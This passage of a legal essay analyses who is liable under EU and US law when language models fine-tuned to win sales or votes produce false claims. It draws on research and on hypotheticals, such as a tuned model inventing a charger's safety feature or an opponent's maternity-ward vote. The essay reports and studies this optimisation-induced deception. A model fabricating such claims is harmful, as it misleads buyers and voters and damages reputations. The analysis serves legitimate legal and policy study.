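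Hacker and Holweg would use the AI Act's threshold for product liability too, since they regard the Act as a product-safety law. Anyone who became a new provider under the Act would automatically become a new manufacturer if Article 8(2)'s other conditions were met. This would be simple, but it works much better with their own test than with the Commission's. If courts applied the Commission's one-third threshold to product liability, almost no fine-tuner would become a manufacturer by modifying a model, even if the fine-tuning made the model dangerous.

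A court could avoid this result by finding that the AI Act sets no threshold for ordinary models. The Act's definition of a substantial modification applies to high-risk systems, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. The directive's second test would then apply, and the marketing firm might meet it because its training changed how the model performs and may have increased the risk that the model invents safety features.

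That test depends on what the developer foresaw. The firm's training for sales might not count as a substantial change if the developer's risk assessment covered it, but responsibility could move to the firm more easily if the developer ignored the possibility. Developers therefore have less reason to write thorough risk assessments. The directive partly corrects this, because a court deciding whether the base model was defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable uses, including any the developer left out.

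### Control over the change

The directive defines a manufacturer's control broadly, to include changes the manufacturer makes itself and changes by others that it "authorises or consents to". A developer that hosts fine-tuning makes the change on its own computers, so the change is within its control. The marketing firm would then not become a manufacturer under Article 8(2), however much it altered the model.

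With downloaded weights, the answer may depend on the licence. Many licences expressly allow users to modify the model, and a claimant could call that consent. A developer would reply that it gave general permission to strangers and had no say in what they did with it. The developer has some support from a recital, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible. But written permission to modify the model goes further than making modification possible. If courts treated every open licence as consent, Article 8(2) would almost never apply to a fine-tuned open model.

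The marketing firm could also be a manufacturer under the directive's ordinary definition, which includes anyone who develops a product or presents itself as the manufacturer by putting its name on one. If the firm sells the tuned model as its own pitch-writing software, a claimant may not need to prove a substantial modification.

The definition also includes companies that develop a product for their own use. A retailer that trains a model and uses it only to write its own pitches could therefore be a manufacturer in Europe, whereas American product liability would generally require it to have distributed the model. The directive's wording also covers products that a company puts into service without selling them. This suggests that Januschewsky's assumption that tools he builds and uses only himself stay outside the new rules does not hold for businesses. A shop that only uses someone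 else's model has not developed anything, so it would not become a manufacturer that way.

### Proving the defect

Suppose the customer burned by the overheating charger lives in Germany. He claims the tuned model was defective because it invented a safety feature. Under Article 10, he has to prove the defect, his injury and the link between them.

The customer's first difficulty is that the model harmed him only through words. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of an Austrian newspaper that had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive now covers software but still excludes information, according to its recitals. The customer would do better to argue, as in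 an American case, that the defect is the model's tendency to invent safety features.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A model that writes dull pitches would not be defective under this test, but one that falsely claims the item it is selling has overheating protection might be.

The directive makes this easier to prove than American law does. Once the customer shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

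Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. The customer then has to show only that the defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The customer still needs some evidence, such as a comparison of the base and tuned models, and the company can rebut the presumption, so Hacker and Holweg slightly overstate its effect when they call it a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof for machine learning.

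The duty to disclose covers only evidence that the company still has. If the marketing firm deleted its training records before the fire, it could argue that it had nothing to hand over. The customer would then have to rely on the presumption for complex cases, or on a national rule against destroying evidence.

### The developer's and fine-tuner's defences

A developer that published its weights can avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. A test that found no deception in the base model would support this defence. The defence is generally not available to a developer that hosts the tuning, because Article 11 rules it out when the defect comes from software or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control.

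The developer could also argue that its model was only a component of the marketing firm's product. The maker of a defective component is not liable if the defect results from the design of the finished product. The firm's decision to reward sales without checking facts looks like such a design choice.

A company that becomes a manufacturer by modifying a product has a defence against liability if the defect relates to a part that its modification did not affect. This makes sense for a rebuilt car, where a mechanic who replaced the brakes should not be liable for the steering. But a language model has no separate part for facts about chargers, and even a small amount of training can influence all of its answers. Comparing the model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning would probably be more useful than looking for the altered part.

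Both companies might argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That time includes any period when the product was still within the manufacturer's control. A developer that hosts a model therefore has to keep up with new research, but one that publishes weights can argue that its control ended at release, unless it can still supply updates. This defence has looked weak for new models since researchers published experiments on training for sales and persuasion.

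### Which losses count

The watch-case buyer could not use the directive to recover her $25. Article 6 covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally. It does not cover money lost to a false sales pitch. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), companies that sell AI agents under their own brands will likewise be strictly liable for harm to people but not for money that an agent loses.

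If the case gave her a rash, the directive would cover that injury and any resulting financial losses, such as medical bills. The man with the charger could claim for his burns and his private furniture, but not for the charger itself if that was the defective product. He would no longer have to bear the first €500 of property damage, as the old rules required. The directive also covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not annoyance about the wrong watch case.

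### Dates and national laws

The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. In May 2026 the EU corrected this date, which was 9 December in the original text. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, including the versions of Llama and Qwen that El and Zou tuned. Whether software was a product under those rules was disputed.

A model that the marketing firm tunes and releases in 2027 could come under the new directive even if the base model does not. The firm might then face strict liability while the developer argued about whether the old directive covered its model at all. A developer that hosts the tuning would have more trouble separating the tuned model from the base model, because its own service would first run the tuned version in 2027.

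An EU directive also needs national legislation, because it does not normally impose duties on private companies directly. The law firm Reed Smith's late-summer survey, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished this legislation, while twelve countries had drafts. The firm knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

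Germany's parliament passed its implementing law on 8 October, and the law applies from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria published a draft, but Januschewsky found no government bill in parliament on 4 December. If a country misses the deadline, its courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay.

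Countries generally can't make the rules stricter or more lenient, but some differences remain. Finland won't allow the defence that no one could have discovered the defect, while Germany keeps it for most products. Reed Smith also reports that Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make the presumption for complex cases easier for claimants to use. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive permits this.

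### National negligence law

People whose losses the directive does not cover can turn to national law. The buyer may have a contract claim or a consumer remedy against the shop. To win a case against the marketing firm or the developer, she would usually have to prove that it was careless, and in some countries carelessness is not enough when the only loss is money. Germany's general negligence rule, for example, covers harm to health and property but not purely financial loss.

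German law also lets people claim damages when someone breaches a statute that protects individuals, and Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is such a statute. They rely on a 2023 ruling in which the Court of Justice held that EU rules on vehicle approval protect individual car buyers. Germany's highest civil court later allowed buyers of diesel cars with illegal emissions software to recover part of the price, so such claims can cover purely financial losses.

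The buyer would still have to identify a rule that the marketing firm broke. The firm's tuning was too small to make it a model provider, so it had no model documentation duties to breach. Article 5 protects people's financial interests more directly, but only against significant harm, so the argument is more promising for someone a tuned model persuaded to hand over their savings.

A company's duties can also grow after a complaint. In 2013, Germany's highest civil court held that Google could be liable for defamatory suggestions in its search box once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg believe the same principle applies to anyone who develops, tunes or offers a language model. Each company would have to do what is reasonable given its control over the system, so a developer that hosts the tuned model would have to do more than one that only published the weights. But the 2013 case was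 about personal reputation, and a court might not extend it to a $25 purchase.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such cases easier. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have presumed that the fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law.

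The directive would have helped the watch-case buyer only a little. Her case involves no high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied. A court could have presumed that the marketing firm's carelessness led to the silicone claim, but only if she proved the carelessness and the court considered the causal link excessively difficult to prove. National law would still have decided whether she could recover her $25.

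The European Parliament argued about the withdrawal in October 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want new liability rules. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the omnibus, replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook and that parts of it are not yet in force.

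Kokalari has a reasonable case for waiting, especially since no court has yet issued a judgment under the new product-liability rules. But the AI Act does not compensate victims, and waiting will not change that. The case for new rules also has a gap, because its supporters mostly discuss dangerous agents, and an act written for those cases could easily leave out ordinary false advertising. A new law would help the buyer recover her money from the marketing firm or the developer only if it covered purely financial losses, which neither the revised directive nor the withdrawn one set out to do.

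## When the deception wins votes

Most of the remedies in the watch case depend on a purchase or an injury, and a misled voter usually has neither. Suppose a candidate for a state legislature hires a political consultant, who downloads a model and tunes it on the choices of simulated voters. The campaign gives the tuned model a research file and asks for a statement on health care. The model writes that the candidate's opponent took $40,000 from a hospital chain and then voted to close the county's only maternity ward. The file mentions neither the payment nor the vote, and neither happened. The campaign posts the statement, and its candidate wins.

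The consultant is the fine-tuner here, and the campaign is the deployer. The example goes beyond the election task that El and Zou tested, in which models wrote about candidates from the candidates' own biographies. They highlight a phrase from a tuned model, "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", which is an opinion. In the example, the payment and the vote are claims of fact, so the law has at least some basis for addressing them.

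### Why a buyer's remedies fail

A campaign that asks for votes isn't selling anything, so American and European consumer law generally doesn't cover its claims. A misled voter has paid no money that she could recover, and she can't take back her ballot. Product liability doesn't help her either, because she has no physical injury.

The only buyer is the campaign, which paid the consultant. If the consultant promised a model that kept to the research file, the campaign could sue for breach of contract, but it has little reason to complain because it won.

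The opponent's loss is more definite, but she would struggle to prove what caused it. Rerunning the base model could show that the tuning caused the statement, but she would still have to prove that the statement decided the election. Suppose she lost by 1,000 votes and the statement reached 20,000 voters. To change the result, it would have had to move just over 500 of them, or about one in 40, from her to the winner. Ballots are secret, so she can't identify those voters. The winner could also argue that an honest statement would have worked as well, citing Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a model did not become more persuasive when told to use made-up information.

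### The constitutional protection of political lies

In the United States, the larger obstacle is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor. Congress had made that lie a crime. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law, six to three.

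Four of the six justices held that speech does not lose its protection just because it is false. They treated fraud and defamation differently because those lies cause someone a recognised harm. Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justice Elena Kagan, applied a test that is easier for a law to pass, but he was especially wary of prosecuting political lies. He thought such lies were more likely to change what people do, but that prosecuting them was also more dangerous because a prosecution could itself swing an election. Misleading commercial advertising has no comparable protection, so a made-up claim that is illegal in a sales pitch may be lawful in a campaign speech.

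Lower courts have since rejected several state laws against campaign falsehoods. In 2010, the anti-abortion group Susan B. Anthony List planned a billboard accusing Congressman Steve Driehaus of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion. He complained to Ohio's election commission, and the billboard's owner refused to display the message. A federal appeals court struck down Ohio's law in 2016, more than five years after Driehaus lost his seat. The court objected partly because the law also covered commercial intermediaries, such as the billboard company. A statute that punished a developer for a customer's campaign claims would invite the same objection.

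The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026) cites similar rulings from Massachusetts and North Carolina. The two groups filed it in the dispute over California's attempt to regulate election deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos.

### California's two deepfake laws

In July 2024, Christopher Kohls posted a parody video in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". That September, California's governor signed two laws on deceptive election media. AB 2839 let officials and anyone who received such media sue the people who distributed it. AB 2655 required large online platforms to remove it near an election. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute say in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024) that they sued within minutes of the signing.

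Judge John Mendez struck down California's anti-deepfake law, AB 2655, in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). FIRE and TechFreedom explain that he found that the law conflicted with Section 230's protection for online services. California appealed, and both sides filed briefs in early 2026.

Mendez ruled on AB 2839 later the same month, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). The law covered media likely to harm a candidate but not media likely to help one, which he considered viewpoint discrimination. California therefore had to satisfy *strict scrutiny*, which meant showing that the law used the least restrictive means of serving a compelling interest.

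He accepted that protecting elections was a compelling interest. But he found that the law went well beyond defamation, because it required only a likelihood of harm, and beyond fraud, because it did not require anyone to rely on the falsehood or suffer a loss. Even a supporter of the law conceded, in the *Brief of Amicus Curiae the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025), that it "sweeps more broadly" than laws against impersonation.

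Mendez suggested narrower alternatives, such as a law limited to false statements about when, where and how to vote, or one that only candidates who had been harmed could use. He also accepted evidence that fact-checking, including by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, could do part of what the law was meant to do. Grok would be an odd remedy for the maternity-ward statement, because one language model would be correcting another and voters would have to see the correction before they voted.

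### Whom the state laws bind

According to MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content*, 31 states have enacted laws on AI-generated election content. Most require a label, and many apply only in the 90 days before an election. Four states, including Minnesota and Texas, ban deceptive deepfakes even when they are labeled. The table shows six state laws that courts or lawmakers have recently examined.

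| Law | What it covers | Whom it binds | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Deceptive audio and visual media | Distributors | Court struck it down |
| California AB 2655 | The same kind of media | Large platforms | Court struck it down; state appealed |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Deceptive advertisements depicting people | Distributors | Court struck it down |
| Montana SB 25 | AI media that misrepresent candidates | Campaigns and political groups | Court blocked it for two plaintiffs |
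| Minnesota's 2023 law | Deepfakes meant to influence elections | Distributors | Remains in force during litigation |
| New York Election Law § 14-106 | Deceptive media, including text | Distributors and publishers | In force |

None of these laws makes anyone liable for training a model. According to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley Rein, in most states the candidate in a deepfake can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the advertisement. The campaign is therefore the main target. The consultant would also be a target if it posted the statement itself, but the developer generally would not be one.

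Most of these laws would not cover the statement anyway, because it is plain text. New York's is an exception, since the New York State Senate's text of the statute includes "text" among deceptive media. But the definition also requires a convincing appearance, which seems to suit images and recordings better. A bill to amend the statute, described in Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York SB 9678 (Materially Deceptive Media in Political Communications)*, would require labels only from distributors with "actual knowledge" that the media are deceptive. A campaign that never checked its model's claims could say it did not know they were deceptive.

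Focusing on deepfakes also catches some true speech. FIRE and TechFreedom cite an AI-made Republican attack ad that used Democrat James Talarico's own words. Peter Loge, who directs a project on ethics in political communication at George Washington University, told City & State (2026) that the means of deception matters less than the deception. He was discussing an AI video in New York's race for governor, but his point applies equally to a false sentence without a video.

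Label requirements are also open to constitutional challenge. In Montana, a political committee sent out flyers with photographs of candidates altered to include pride flags and preferred pronouns. Three candidates complained under the state's law, which MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes as requiring disclaimers on negative AI-generated advertisements. In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters found that the law probably failed strict scrutiny. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* notes that she protected only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

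Hawaii's law covered anyone who recklessly distributed deceptive media while disregarding the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters" (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). All campaign advertising is meant to change votes, so that part of the test did little to separate harmful messages from ordinary ones.

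Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes has stayed in force so far for procedural reasons. An appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court did not have to decide whether the ban was constitutional.

Minnesota has also tried to regulate the technology's provider directly, but for fake nude images. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought this law would be easier to defend than California's because it does not restrict political speech. A federal court has twice refused to block it. The second time, the judge stressed that the AI company xAI had been slow to sue, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). The law may show that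 states can regulate a model's output, but it offers little support for regulating what a model writes about a legislator's record.

Wiley Rein found no federal law on these advertisements as of June 2026. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which senators from both parties reintroduced in 2025, would ban people from knowingly distributing deceptive AI-generated images, audio or video of candidates for federal office. It would not cover the maternity-ward statement, both because the statement is text and because the race is for a state legislature.

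### The opponent's defamation claim

Suing for defamation is the opponent's most direct remedy, because defamation covers false statements of fact that damage someone's reputation. The invented $40,000 payment is a strong basis for a claim because it suggests corruption, but the invented vote is a weaker one. Driehaus also sued Susan B. Anthony List for defamation, and in 2013 a federal judge ruled against him, reasoning that falsely linking a politician to a mainstream political position is not defamatory.

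She also has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The Supreme Court imposed this requirement on public officials in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). In later cases, the Court explained that recklessness requires serious doubts about the truth, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A failure to investigate does not prove such doubts, but deliberately avoiding the truth can.

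This test fits optimization-induced deception poorly because the relevant knowledge may be spread across several companies. The consultant may have seen invented votes in the training data without publishing anything, while the campaign that published the statement may not have doubted it. The opponent could try to attribute the consultant's knowledge to the campaign, since principals often answer for what their agents know. But *Sullivan* makes that difficult, because the Court looked for knowledge in the people responsible for publishing the advertisement, even though the *Times* had articles in its own files that contradicted it.

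Her position improves if she complains quickly. If she sends the campaign the official voting record and it keeps the statement online, the campaign can no longer claim that it had no doubts. A campaign would also struggle to make that claim if it received test results showing that its model often made things up, and then published without checking. A careless campaign therefore has a reason not to test its model, though an email telling the consultant to skip the test would be useful evidence of deliberate avoidance.

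The developer is harder to hold liable. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim over a ChatGPT answer that falsely linked him to embezzlement. The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings about errors and found no actual malice. Voters who read a campaign post don't see such warnings, so that part of the reasoning would not help the campaign. If Congress passed the AI LEAD Act, it could give the opponent a claim against the developer, but a court would still have to apply the First Amendment.

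Defamation law also doesn't cover falsehoods that damage no one's reputation. The tuned model may mislead voters just as much by inventing a rise in local crime or exaggerating its own candidate's record.

### Fundraising and voting procedure

False claims that raise money are easier to punish than false claims that win votes. In *Illinois v. Telemarketing Associates* (2003), the Supreme Court held that states can bring fraud cases against fundraisers who mislead donors about how their donations will be used. Federal election law also prohibits raising money by falsely claiming to act for a candidate or party. If a consultant tuned a model to increase donations and it began generating false promises that a sponsor would match every gift, donors who gave because of those promises would lose money much as a deceived buyer does. A fraud case would still require proof that someone knew the promises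 were false, and a campaign could say that the model generated them without anyone's knowledge.

State consumer law may sometimes cover fundraising too. In 2023, a federal appeals court let Minnesota continue investigating WinRed, a Republican fundraising platform, over donation forms with pre-checked boxes for recurring payments.

States also have more freedom to prohibit lies about voting procedure. The Supreme Court wrote in 2018 that it did not doubt their power to ban messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The word "intended" matters because a model tuned to help one side might learn to give the other side's supporters the wrong polling date even if nobody asked it to.

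The best-known example was deliberate. Before New Hampshire's 2024 presidential primary, thousands of voters received calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice urging them not to vote. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million for disguising where they came from. The phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million, and the maker of the voice-cloning software paid nothing. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of voter suppression in 2025.

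### High-risk election systems in Europe

The European Union relies more on duties that apply before anyone votes. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its intended use is to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how individuals vote. The category excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for planning a canvassing route. The consultant's model writes statements for voters to read, so it is probably high-risk.

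The campaign could argue that its staff approve every statement, so voters see the campaign's words and not the model's output. That argument would exempt almost any writing tool that a person supervises. The Act separately exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they only improve work that a person has already completed. A tool that corrects a speechwriter's grammar might qualify for this exemption, but one that produces accusations about an opponent should not.

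The consultant is the provider if it supplies the tool under its own name. The campaign could be the provider instead if it commissions the tool and puts it into use under the campaign's name. Under Article 25, the campaign could also become a provider without training a model, by repurposing an ordinary writing system to win votes.

A provider of such a system has to assess risks to fundamental rights, test and document the system, arrange for human oversight and make sure it keeps automatic logs. The tests could reveal invented votes, and the logs could show which prompt produced them, but these duties do not require every political claim to be true. When a campaign converts another company's system into a high-risk one, that company must normally share technical information with the campaign. The company is exempt if it clearly ruled out such a conversion, so a developer that bans election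 uses also limits what it has to hand over.

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027. They will not apply during France's presidential election in spring 2027, though they should be in place for the European Parliament elections of 2029. Until the duties take effect, the Act's ban on harmful manipulation is the closest fit among the nine prohibitions in the European Commission's overview. A regulator would have to show that the maternity-ward statement caused significant harm, and it is unclear whether a misinformed vote counts as such harm.

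### The political advertising regulation

A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It covers companies that provide advertising services and the *sponsor*, for whom someone prepares or publishes an advertisement. The sponsor here is the campaign, which must tell its service providers that the advertisement is political and give them accurate information about who is paying.

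A consultant that writes or places advertisements is a service provider, and must keep records of its work, its fees and the sponsor's identity for seven years. It is less clear whether a consultant that only tunes a model is also a service provider. The regulation excludes purely ancillary services, but tuning hardly seems ancillary when it shapes every sentence the campaign publishes. A developer that sells general access to a model has a stronger case for being excluded.

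Publishers must label political advertisements with the sponsor's name and the election concerned, and provide a notice with further details. Online targeting that uses personal data generally requires the person's explicit consent. Campaigns that use such targeting must disclose whether AI helped to select the audience or deliver the advertisement, but the regulation does not require them to disclose whether AI wrote it. Nor does it require the advertisement to be true, so a correctly labelled post could still contain the invented vote.

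Fines can reach 6% of a sponsor's or service provider's annual income, budget or turnover. Google and Meta both stopped carrying political advertising in the EU in 2025 and blamed the regulation. Campaigns can still post unpaid messages on those platforms, and a fine-tuned model may be just as useful for writing them.

National laws in Europe also give the opponent remedies. German courts, for example, can order someone to stop repeating a false factual claim even if nobody has proved that the person was at fault. Polish law goes further and lets candidates ask a court to rule within 24 hours on false campaign material. Fast rulings help before an election, but they can lead to mistakes. In 2019, the European Court of Human Rights found that Polish courts had violated a local candidate's freedom of expression under this procedure.

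### Duties before the vote

Liability is weak after an election, which is a good reason to consider duties that apply before it. Damages awarded years later do not let voters vote again, and many political falsehoods have no individual victim who could sue. The consultant's decision to reward the model only for winning votes comes months before the election, when it is still easy to correct.

FIRE and TechFreedom object that lawmakers have little evidence of a problem. They cite Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed 78 election deepfakes and concluded that political misinformation is not an AI problem. Their objection is a fair criticism of laws that single out deepfakes, but the review dates from 2024 and did not test models trained to win votes.

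The more serious danger is that companies would have to judge political truth. Suppose the opponent never voted to close the ward but did vote for a budget that cut the hospital's funding, and the ward closed a year later. Her critics would say she voted to close it, and she would call that a lie. The dispute over Driehaus's abortion vote was similar. A developer facing a fine for letting a false claim through would probably block both sides' versions or refuse political customers. Small campaigns would suffer most because they have fewer writers to fall back on.

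A narrower duty would avoid much of this. The consultant could check whether the campaign's research file supports each factual claim, without deciding who is right. The check would flag the $40,000 payment because nothing in the file mentions it. It would also flag the maternity-ward claim until the campaign added the budget vote to the file and decided to defend its interpretation. A dishonest campaign could still put falsehoods in the file, but someone would have done so knowingly, and defamation and fraud cases usually lack evidence of that knowledge.

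The consultant is best placed to carry this duty because it chooses the reward and can compare the model's claims before and after tuning. A developer that published the model's weights has no access to the research file. Even a developer that hosts the model would need to read a campaign's private strategy documents to make the same comparison, and many campaigns would reasonably object.

If the duty to test applied only to political messages, an American court might treat it as a content-based restriction and apply strict scrutiny. A duty to test any model tuned for persuasion would be easier to defend, because it would treat a watch advertisement and a campaign statement alike.

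A dispute over California's AB 2013 may show how much disclosure a state can require. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish information about their training data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that a district court refused to block the law and that xAI appealed. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supports transparency because the companies control most of the information about how their systems work. The law's definition of a developer includes those who substantially modify a system, and it mentions fine-tuning. But the law covers systems for public use, so it probably doesn't cover a tool that a consultant builds for one campaign. Even if it did, a description of the data might not reveal that the model was rewarded for winning votes.

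## Dividing the loss among the parties

A court that holds several companies liable for the same false claims still has to decide how much each pays. That decision matters most when one of them has run out of money. In the watch case, that could easily be the marketing firm, since a small agency may close before a lawsuit ends.

### A $52,000 loss and a bankrupt fine-tuner

Suppose a shop publishes a million pitches from a tuned model and 2.60% of them are deceptive, the rate El and Zou measured for Llama after TFB training. That makes 26,000 deceptive pitches. Many readers buy nothing, so assume each deceptive pitch costs buyers $2 on average, or $52,000 in total. The buyers sue together, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the shop ($31,200), 30% on the fine-tuner ($15,600) and 10% on the developer ($5,200). The fine-tuner then goes bankrupt and pays nothing.

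Under *several liability*, each company owes only its own percentage of the loss. The buyers collect $36,400 from the shop and the developer but do not recover the other $15,600.

Under *joint and several liability*, the buyers can collect all $52,000 from any one of the three. If they choose the developer, it can recover the shop's $31,200 through a *contribution claim*, a claim by one defendant against another for the other's share. But the developer may have to absorb the bankrupt firm's share as well as its own. It would then end up paying $20,800, which is 40% of the loss, although it was 10% at fault.

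The developer pays less under *reallocation*. The court divides the missing $15,600 between the shop and the developer six to one, in proportion to their fault. The shop pays about $44,570 in total and the developer about $7,430, and the buyers still recover their full loss.

Some states use a threshold instead. In Texas, according to LegalFix's *Joint and Several Liability Laws and Proportionate/Proportional Responsibility*, a defendant can owe the whole loss only if it is more than 50% at fault. The shop alone would have to cover the fine-tuner's share.

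| Rule, with the fine-tuner bankrupt | Buyers recover | Shop pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $36,400 | $31,200 | $5,200 |
| Joint and several, collected from the developer | $52,000 | $31,200 | $20,800 |
| Reallocation | $52,000 | $44,570 | $7,430 |
| Joint liability only above 50% fault | $52,000 | $46,800 | $5,200 |

A threshold makes small disagreements about fault expensive, and no jury can measure fault to within one percentage point. If the jury had put exactly 50% on the shop and 40% on the fine-tuner, the buyers would recover only $31,200. Moving one point from the fine-tuner to the shop would raise their recovery by $20,800.

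### Which rule applies where

Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's survey last updated in June 2026, lists seven states with pure joint and several liability, including Massachusetts and Virginia, and 14 with pure several liability, including Florida and Georgia. The other 29 have some mixture.

These categories are rough. The survey lists Connecticut under pure several liability, but the law firm White and Williams notes that Connecticut courts reallocate a share the claimant can't collect. California is in the mixed group, but it keeps joint liability for economic damages, the only kind the watch-case buyers have.

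The rules also mainly cover tort claims, such as negligence. Colorado's covers actions for death or for injury to a person or property. If the buyers sue the shop because the product did not match its description, they are claiming breach of contract, and the shop probably owes them the full loss whatever the marketing firm did. Several liability therefore threatens the buyers less than the table suggests, as long as the shop is solvent.

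People have argued about joint liability for decades. The American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on lawsuits, objects in *Joint and Several Liability* that a defendant with 5% of the responsibility can end up paying for everyone. The usual reply, given in Kennedys' *The consequences of being even 1% liable*, is that leaving an innocent victim with nothing would be worse. Reallocation answers much of the objection as long as the shop can pay. If the shop fails too, the developer owes all $52,000 under either rule. If thousands of small firms have tuned a developer's model, the developer could in effect become the insurer of every one that goes bankrupt, so it has a stronger objection than a company facing a single lawsuit.

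Under the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A company can't reduce what it owes the victim by showing that a third party also contributed to the damage. National law governs how the companies then divide the loss among themselves. Germany's civil code spreads an insolvent company's share among the others, much like reallocation. If every liable company is insolvent or has ceased to exist, a country may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably one not funded with public money. These rules would apply to the burns from the overheating charger but not to the $52,000, which is a purely financial loss.

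Under the directive, a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its own product can also make a binding promise not to seek repayment from that company. A small firm that tunes a model for a large software company could ask for this promise. A large developer can't rely on the same provision, although national contract law might still enforce a similar promise.

### Claims between the companies

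States differ on how to calculate contribution. FindLaw lists equal division and comparative fault as the usual methods. With three solvent companies, the developer would owe $17,333 under equal division instead of $5,200.

Alabama applies pure joint liability and generally bars wrongdoers from seeking contribution from one another. According to Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, the main exception is a valid indemnity agreement, in which one company promises to cover another's liability. Without one, a developer that paid the buyers $52,000 in Alabama might recover nothing from the shop.

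Settling early can also be costly. In most states, a company that settles can't claim contribution from another company unless the settlement also ended that company's liability to the victims. If the developer paid the buyers $20,000 to end only its own liability, it would probably have to bear the full amount.

The deadline for a contribution claim generally runs from the date of payment, not the date of the original wrong. The marketing firm could therefore face a claim from the developer years after the buyers have lost their right to sue the firm. It has good reason to keep its training records at least that long.

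*Indemnity* moves the whole loss from one company to another, whereas contribution shares it. The law sometimes imposes indemnity without a contract. For example, a manufacturer may have to indemnify an innocent retailer that sold its defective product. The shop would struggle to use that rule here because it bears 60% of the fault.

### Fault shares and causal shares

The fine-tuner's 30% reflects how badly it behaved compared with the other two. It does not measure how many deceptive pitches the tuning caused. El and Zou's untuned Llama already misrepresented products in 2.28% of its pitches, so by the attribution formula, tuning explains only about 12% of the tuned model's deceptive pitches. That is 3,200 of the 26,000, or $6,400 of the loss. (The 12% is a shaky estimate, but it is good enough for an illustration.)

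A solvent fine-tuner could reasonably object to paying $15,600 when its tuning added only $6,400 of harm. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000) would have the jury first divide the damages by cause, if the evidence allows it, and then compare responsibility within each part. The fine-tuner would owe 30% of the $6,400, which is $1,920. The shop and the developer would split the other $45,600 six to one. Including their shares of the $6,400, they would owe about $42,930 and $7,150 respectively.

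The objection is much weaker if the fine-tuner should also have checked the tuned model before delivery. The 12% covers only the deception that the training added, but a check would also have caught the kinds of false claims the model made up before the training. If a reasonable check would have prevented 80% of the deceptive pitches, then skipping it was a but-for cause of $41,600 of the loss. The causal share depends on which act or omission the court examines, and a jury that settles on 30% could easily be thinking of the missing check.

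The developer's share of the fault, by contrast, was smaller than its causal contribution. None of the pitches would exist without its model, and most of the deceptive ones would have appeared even without the tuning. The jury still gave it only 10% of the fault, perhaps because the developer had no way to see the shop's stock and had warned customers that the model sometimes invents details.

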